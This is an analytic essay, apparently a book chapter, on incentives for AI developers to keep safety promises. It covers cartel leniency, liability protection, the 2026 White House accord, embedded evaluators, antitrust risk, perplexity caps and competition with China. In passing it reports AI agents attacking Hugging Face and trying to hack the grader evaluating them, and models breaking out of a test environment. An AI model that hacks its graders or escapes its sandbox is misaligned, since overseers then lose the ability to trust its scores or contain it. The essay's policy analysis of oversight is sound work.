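Competition authorities get companies to report each other by offering leniency to those that confess. A cartel is a secret agreement between rivals, usually to fix prices, and its members are often the only witnesses. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins, and to its employees who cooperate. About one company a year applied under an earlier scheme, which made immunity less certain. Applications rose to about one a month under the new policy, and later went higher.

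More confessions could simply mean more cartels, so the economist Nathan Miller fitted a model to twenty years of American cases. He estimated that leniency raised the rate at which authorities detected cartels by 62 per cent and lowered the rate at which new ones formed by 59 per cent. These figures depend on the model because nobody can count the cartels that stayed secret.

Suppose both developers in the table have broken their promises and each can prove that the other did. With a penalty of 4 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, each expects 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if both keep quiet. If one confesses first and escapes the penalty, it keeps its gain of 1, while the other ends up with −3. Each therefore has a reason to confess before the other does, and the chance of detection rises to almost 100 per cent. If both expect this and have an even chance of confessing first, breaking the promise is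 worth −1 on average, less than the 0 from keeping it.

AI companies more often break safety promises alone, and then leniency can backfire. A developer that broke its promise while its rival kept its own would have gained 5, and could keep all of it by confessing. An authority should therefore cancel the fine but still take away the profit. For the same reason, American cartel members that confess have to compensate their victims. When a company acts alone, it may be more useful to offer leniency to the managers and contractors who took part, since they have the evidence.

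### Legal protection for certified developers

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ohio has offered businesses a similar bargain since 2018. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard can use its compliance as a defence if victims of a data breach sue it for negligence.

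Such protection could reduce punished compliance, because a careful developer would get a benefit in return for its extra costs that a careless rival would not. It could also end up rewarding paperwork. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, and a $20 million certificate would cut that by $150 million. The certificate is worth a net $130 million to the developer even if it does nothing for safety. If one certifier insisted on a four-week delay that cost the developer $190 million, the developer would look for another certifier that accepted documents instead.

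An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors reported more accurately when the factories they inspected did not choose or pay them. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

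AI certifiers could work under the same rules, though a pollution reading is much easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. The law could also withdraw protection from a developer that hid evidence from its certifier, which would give victims' lawyers a reason to look for it. Full immunity would still weaken the other incentives, since a developer that can't be sued has no reason to buy insurance and no premium to reduce. A more limited protection would exempt certified developers from punitive damages but leave them liable for their victims' actual losses. Without punitive damages, though, developers would no longer be charged for near misses, which is the part of Weil's proposal meant to prevent catastrophes.

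## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

Fines and liability can make carelessness more expensive, but they leave developers racing each other. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began discussing slowing down together, which would be a more direct remedy.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow the growth of AI's abilities. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about that summer, and progress had become much faster. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

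He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
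3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models. Researchers can learn much about deception and loss of control by studying today's models. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for this.

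The value of a slowdown depends partly on whether researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models. If each new generation fails in ways that its predecessors never did, much of the work can't start until the new models exist, and a slowdown mainly postpones it. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views, because researchers now have a real case to study, but few people had prepared for one like it.

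Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, welcomed the essay on the day it appeared. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. An endorsement does not oblige a company to act, and a company that expects to fall behind has a strong incentive to praise a slowdown.

### The White House accord

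On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text. The accord itself set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December:

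| Layer | What it should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
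| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of this limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company meets its minimum standards even if those standards are inadequate.

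The deadlines are also less strict than they appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it very little to do, and still meet the deadline.

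The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals might never learn of a breach and couldn't respond to it. An accord like this does little by itself to meet the compliance condition, although a company that publicly claimed to follow it and didn't could face legal action under laws against misleading the public.

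The government could still punish a signatory informally, through contracts or public criticism. But one of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Companies have seen this administration punish a developer for keeping its safety limits, but not yet for lacking them.

### Amodei's November proposals

Two months after the accord, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would stop them from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The fifth principle is to slow frontier development as a whole.

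The first three principles would mostly give outsiders more information, and only the last two would slow development. Putting all five in a law would fix the accord's main weakness, which is that developers can refuse to join or quietly leave. It would also keep a careful developer from falling behind rivals that are not among the six signatories, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic announced some voluntary steps with the essay, including the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Because the wait is fixed, it slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If one round of improvement takes 60 days, the wait extends it to 74 and the pace falls by 19 per cent. If AI later cuts a round to 10 days, the wait extends it to 24 and the pace falls by 58 per cent. The wait also limits development to 26 rounds a year, however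 short the rounds become.

A waiting period is also easy to check, because an evaluator only needs to know when a model was finished and when staff first used it for research. But it doesn't limit how much a developer can achieve in a single round. Developers could respond by making fewer, larger jumps, which might be harder to test than many small ones.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

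Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies to verify that each company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Embedded evaluators could tell how a company trained a model and whether staff skipped a promised check, which an outsider can't learn by testing the finished model for a few weeks. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

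Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, gave six METR staff members this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

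| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff with employee-like access; others with less | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Broad for METR | Limited to an agreed scope for each |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which may notice different problems, but Anthropic's probably gives a better chance of finding a breach that nobody had thought to look for. This difference can determine whether safety promises hold. Suppose evaluators can see 90 per cent of the places where a breach might occur, notice half of the breaches there, and publish 90 per cent of what they notice. Rivals then learn of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41 per cent of breaches. If the agreed scope covers only half of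 the places where a breach might occur, the figure falls to about 23 per cent. When the two developers in the table met repeatedly and valued the next round 0.8 times as much as the current one, a rival had to catch at least a quarter of breaches for promises to hold, so only the broader access would be enough.

Delays in publishing weaken the deterrent too. In the same game, with every breach detected, keeping the promise paid if *d*, the value of the next round, was at least 0.5. If the rival learns of a breach one round late, the breaker gets 5 twice before retaliation begins, so keeping pays only when

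3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 5*d* + *d*² / (1 − *d*)

This simplifies to *d*² ≥ 0.5, so *d* has to be at least about 0.71. A round is roughly the time between two major model releases, which may be only a few months. A delay that gives a company time to fix a security hole is reasonable, but one that lasts until after the next release could make the evaluators much less useful.

The comparison with banks also has a weak point. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. The bank may pay fees towards their cost, but it can't choose or dismiss them. AI evaluators can't order a company to change its practices, and since both companies let them in voluntarily, either can presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason not to be too troublesome.

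How evaluators are paid is a separate problem. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation whose reputation depends on its access could still be harmed by losing it. One remedy, suggested by the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, is for someone other than the company to assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. If a law also required a public explanation whenever a company dismissed its evaluators, a dismissal would alert the public to a possible problem.

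If every frontier developer had trustworthy evaluators, commitments that depend on what competitors do would be less likely to lapse for lack of evidence about those competitors. So far only some of the companies have such evaluators, and the accord's auditors may prove much weaker.

### How antitrust law can punish a safety agreement

Under American antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is highly suspect, because cartels do the same. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge others, including most technical standards, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

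A shared test for biological risks probably falls into the more lenient category, but an agreement not to release a stronger model before June looks much more like a limit on output.

Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down would make a very similar argument. Government support would not necessarily protect them either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. That precedent matters to the accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly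 to establish standards and best practices.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Less than three months later, no ruling seems to be public.

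The subscribers may well lose. Courts require facts that point to an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Each company may also slow down for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with its training delay. But a statement like "we will slow down if you do" makes a safety promise stable in the repeated game, and a cartel without a written contract keeps its prices up with the same kind of conditional promise. A lawyer trying to keep a company out of court would therefore advise its chief executive not to say it.

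Damages can be large because private plaintiffs who win get three times their loss. If 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year through an illegal slowdown, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. That is 3,600 times the maximum fine under SB 53 for a developer that breaks its own safety framework. Even a small chance of such a judgment gives developers a reason to keep racing.

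Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are legally allowed to agree on when to release models could also agree to keep selling old ones at high prices, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two kinds of agreement apart.

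In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. American law offers several partial protections. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. They can register a joint research project, which generally limits damages to the actual loss. They can also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

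Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests, incident reports and evaluators, and it could appear within months. It seems much less adequate for a limit on the pace of development, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold something their customers want. A law that sets the limit is safer than a waiver that lets the companies choose one, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, and the public would have some say in the rule.

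### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Any joint limit needs a measure, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity, a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

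Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive words in a text. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

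The measure is attractive because it is a single number, tends to improve smoothly as models get larger, and does not require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear first. Computing it also takes very little time, unlike a laboratory trial of biological risk. But the number has no natural connection to human ability. Language models have predicted the next word better than people for years, including models that could not reliably do simple arithmetic. Somebody would have to decide which score corresponds to a dangerous level of general ability, and the answer could change.

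Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

Companies usually want a high score on a test, but this limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse. A model that chooses between two words, gives the likelier one a probability of 90 per cent, and is right 90 per cent of the time has a perplexity of 1.38. If the company alters the output so that the same word gets only 60 per cent, perplexity rises to 1.74. The model still ranks that word first and is just as useful. Evaluators could undo this trick if they could inspect the model and rescale its probabilities, but they would have to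 know to look for it.

Even if developers measured honestly, they could get around a limit on how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as writing software. Reinforcement learning can make the model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may make them worse. A developer that reached the limit could therefore stop improving the model's predictions and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning. The limit would then be ineffective and possibly harmful, because training that rewards a model for its score can teach it to pursue the score itself. In the Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, the agents tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them.

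Capping computing power has similar defects. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. Better algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than extra computing power has.

Both companies have a stake in this, since a limit on one kind of training hurts whichever developer depends on it most. Still, Kaplan's objections seem right, and they apply to some extent to any limit based on a single number. A better limit would combine perplexity with tests of what a model can do after all its training. Embedded evaluators could choose some of those tests in secret after the model is finished, so the company could do little to prepare for them. This would lose much of the simplicity that made perplexity attractive.

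### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies bend regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, saying the company stirred up fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why Amodei should help set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way.

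How much a leader gains depends on the kind of rule. Safety work with a fixed cost favours big companies. If audits and paperwork cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it on them, while one with $500 million spends 20 per cent. Exempting smaller developers, as the state laws partly do, reduces this advantage.

A speed limit that applies equally to everyone would also suit the leader. If the leading model scores 100 on some scale, the next scores 80, and both improve by the maximum 10 per cent a year, the second will always be a fifth behind. A ceiling would help the follower instead. If nobody may go above 110 without better safeguards, the leader soon has to stop, and the follower can catch up. The capture objection is therefore strong against high fixed costs and speed limits, but much weaker against the kind of ceiling that OpenAI proposed.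 Amodei's principles include speed limits, so his critics have a point, although the details of a law would matter more than its broad principles.

The usual reply is that a proposal can serve both its author and the public. The industry-wide rules in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do so. Altman and Musk also backed the idea while their companies were trying to catch up with Anthropic, which is odd if slowing down helps only the leader. But they might just have wanted the leader to slow down.

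Suspicion of the companies' motives is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules. Karpf asks who should set the pace. In most dangerous industries, a legislature or regulator does so after hearing from the companies and their critics.

### Developers in China

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the slowdown may give China the lead without making anyone safer. Amodei calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

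If American developers slow down while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the Americans lose a month of their lead for each month of extra time they gain. For example, if American developers work at half speed for two years, they make one year's progress, so any dangerous level of ability arrives a year later than it would have. Chinese developers make two years' progress in the same period and close the gap by twelve months.

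That is the worst case, because followers learn from leaders by reading published research, studying released models and training their own systems on those models' answers. If half of Chinese developers' progress comes from such sources, that half slows when the Americans do. Chinese developers would then work at three-quarters of their usual speed, make 18 months' progress in the two years, and close the gap by six months instead of twelve. With a lead of eight months, American developers could gain 8 extra months in the worst case and 16 in this one before Chinese developers caught up. The year or two that Amodei hopes for is possible only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, or if something else holds it back.

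Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking safety agreements with China. These aims conflict somewhat, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, and lifting the controls is one of the few things the United States could offer in exchange. As with treaties that use trade as a penalty, the controls would work better as pressure if China could end them by joining an agreement.

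Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow development, but it could help each government learn that the other is worried too. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI. Its supporters would presumably say that Amodei has put the most important step last. But a government that asked China to accept inspectors would have a stronger case if its own companies had already let evaluators in.

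The objection also applies to fewer proposals than some of its supporters think. It counts against a long slowdown by one side, but hardly at all against evaluators, incident reports or a two-week wait between models. American developers race mostly against each other, and a promise that delayed each of them by six weeks would preserve most of an eight-month lead.

### What the companies have given up so far

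Anthropic has given up the most, as far as outsiders can tell. It postponed training its next model and let METR publish reports that Anthropic can't veto, and neither step depended on what its rivals did. The sacrifice is real, but Anthropic can bear it because falling six weeks behind is unlikely to decide the race.

OpenAI has accepted four outside assessors and has interrupted training, though it did so because its models had broken out of a test environment. Its leaders have also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. That would require an enormous sacrifice if they faced the choice, but they don't have to give up anything until then.

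Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors, form teams and hold board meetings. These measures cost money but take very little time, and none of the four seems to have announced a delay of its own. The six companies have also not agreed with each other to limit the pace of development, the second of Amodei's steps and the one that would change the race. The first shared promise that outsiders can check is due on 31 December 2026, when each company should have an auditor and a published plan.
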